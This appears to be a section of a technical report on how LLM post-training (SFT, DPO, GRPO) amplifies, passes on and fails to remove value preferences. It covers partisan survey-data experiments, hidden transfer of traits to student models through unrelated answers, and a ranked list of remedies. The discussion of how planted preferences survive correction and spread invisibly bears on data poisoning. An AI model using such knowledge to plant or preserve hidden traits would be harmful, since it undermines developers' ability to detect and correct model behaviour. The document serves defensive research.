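Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested reversal much more systematically. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, divided by party, education or religion, gave different majority answers. For each pair of groups, they built eleven training corpora in which one group's answers made up 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. They then trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in five ways: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order.

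The answers in these fixed corpora came from surveys, and no model wrote or selected data for a successor. Under GRPO the models did sample their own answers, but the reward compared them with the survey answers. The experiment therefore shows how training passes on a given mixture and how well later training can undo it, but not what would happen in a self-preference loop.

To measure amplification, the researchers used balanced data for every stage before the last and an unbalanced mixture for the last. They counted the times a model sided with either group and calculated the percentage that favoured one of them. If 70% of the data favoured Democrats and the model sided with them 85% of the time, amplification was 15 points. The first column of figures below averages the results over models, groups and the eight mixtures that were neither evenly split nor entirely one-sided. The highest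 possible average for a path was 25 points.

| Training path | Mean amplification (points) | Starting models that never reached balance (of 11: Llama, Qwen, OLMo) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT (twice in the removal test) | 15.4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | at most 2 each |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | at most 2 each |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | 4, 5, 8 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | 3, 7, 0 |

These figures are for questions that appeared in the training data with different wording. On questions the data did not cover, preferences shifted in the same direction, but usually by less than the imbalance in the data.

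Part of the amplification comes from the scoring, which counted only each model's most probable option. A model that gave the Democratic answer a probability of 70% on every question would score 100%. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification remained but shrank, most of all for SFT. It largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

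The last column of the table comes from the removal experiments. The researchers first used SFT to produce eleven versions of each model. The Llama versions ranged from almost never siding with Democrats to almost always siding with them. The researchers then applied each path again, trying each of the eleven mixtures in its final stage and looking for one that would bring the model back to an even split.

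A second round of SFT always restored balance, with a final mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic, however extreme the model had been. With DPO, models kept more of their earlier preference. Balanced data left them close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers. In some training paths that included GRPO, no mixture restored balance.

The formula for ideal DPO explains the contrast. Balanced labels give neither answer an advantage, so $D$ is zero and the ideal result is the reference model. Here the reference was the model at the start of the stage, which was already partisan. SFT has no reference and pulls the model toward the shares in the data. The learning rate may also have contributed, because DPO and GRPO used one fortieth of the SFT rate.

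GRPO has a different difficulty. It learns almost nothing when all eight of its sampled answers to a question pick the same option, even a wrong one. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes models so confident that their samples rarely differ, which would explain why GRPO after DPO amplified preferences so little. It would also explain why GRPO so often failed to remove a preference. A new training stage that amplifies preferences little therefore may not be able to remove an existing one.

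Reversed preferences were also easier to undo by editing the weights than original ones were. In two-stage models whose party preference had switched sides, halving the last stage's change to the weights flipped 48% to 59% of the relevant answers back. Where the last stage had kept the original preference, the same edit flipped at most 1%. Instructing the reversed models in a prompt to give the other party's answer changed only 2% to 6% of answers, so a developer who tested the correction with prompts alone would overestimate how secure it is.

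Diluting the corpus with unrelated data did little to prevent amplification, which persisted even when the researchers added five general-knowledge questions for every opinion question. These questions have nothing to do with party, so they add no migrants for this trait. A developer should therefore count only relevant answers toward $m$.

The preferences also spread to other models. Llama models with opposite leanings answered 5,000 questions each from sets on commonsense, general knowledge and mathematics, and smaller student models trained on the answers. The teachers' scores differed by an average of 62.8 points on covered questions. Their students' scores differed in the same direction, but only by 1.5 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Llama and 5.6 for OLMo. The small gaps for Qwen and OLMo are surprising because Cloud and colleagues had seen hidden transfer only between models with a shared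 base.

When Liu and colleagues listed the answer options in reverse order as a control, the link between the data and the model's apparent politics usually reversed too. The models had evidently learned, at least in part, to favour high or low option numbers. So the results are good evidence about how hard a trained tendency is to remove, but weaker evidence about values.

### An order of remedies

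**The first step is to stop the judge from rewarding the trait.** This removes the selection for it. In the migration example, 20% outside data leaves the trait at 70% as long as the judge scores it higher. With a neutral judge, the same data would reduce a fixed trait from 100% to 36% in five rounds and continue to lower it. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words, and length control in self-rewarding models works on the same principle. The drawback is that the model improves less where the trait came with real quality, as longer answers sometimes do. If the judge is also being trained, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends keeping one human-trained model in the pipeline frozen, although that model then can't learn anything more.

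**If the trait is near fixation, the next step is to restore variation.** A judge that divided the trait's odds by 2.72 each round would need about seven rounds to bring it from 99.9% of answers down to half. Filling half the pool with outside answers, 5% of which have the trait, brings it down to 52% at once. Widening the pool restarted a stalled trait in the value dynamics experiment. The cheapest source of variation is the model itself, sampled with fewer restrictions on unlikely words, but this also lets in more bad answers. Human answers cost more, and answers from another model bring that model's habits.

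Once a trait has spread, supervised training on balanced answers is the best-supported way to reverse it, though it can also overwrite useful preferences. Filtering leaves less training data and can miss traits that pass through unrelated text. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) changed the prompts rather than the answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capitals, adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the prompts. Without that instruction, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

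Inoculation can also weaken the wanted trait, as it did with capitals in GPT-4.1. Some prompts still bring out the unwanted trait. A tighter reference penalty also limits inheritance, but it may do lasting harm. In *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), models trained at a $\beta$ of 0.02 and then 0.01 ended up worse at logic than models trained only at 0.01. The models trained at both values also trained for twice as many steps, which could explain some of the loss.

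**Returning to an earlier starting point is best left until last**, because it discards every improvement made since then. Reinitialising removed nearly all the amplification in iterated DPO, and Roe and colleagues suggest that limiting continual post-training may be an effective defence. Correcting the current model instead may not make it equivalent to one that never had the trait. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that models with matching refusals, capabilities and instruction-following still diverged under identical further training, because their pretraining had ended differently. Restarting the weights also leaves the data unchanged. The owl preference survived ten fresh starts, so a developer who returns to an old checkpoint also needs training answers from a model that never acquired the trait.
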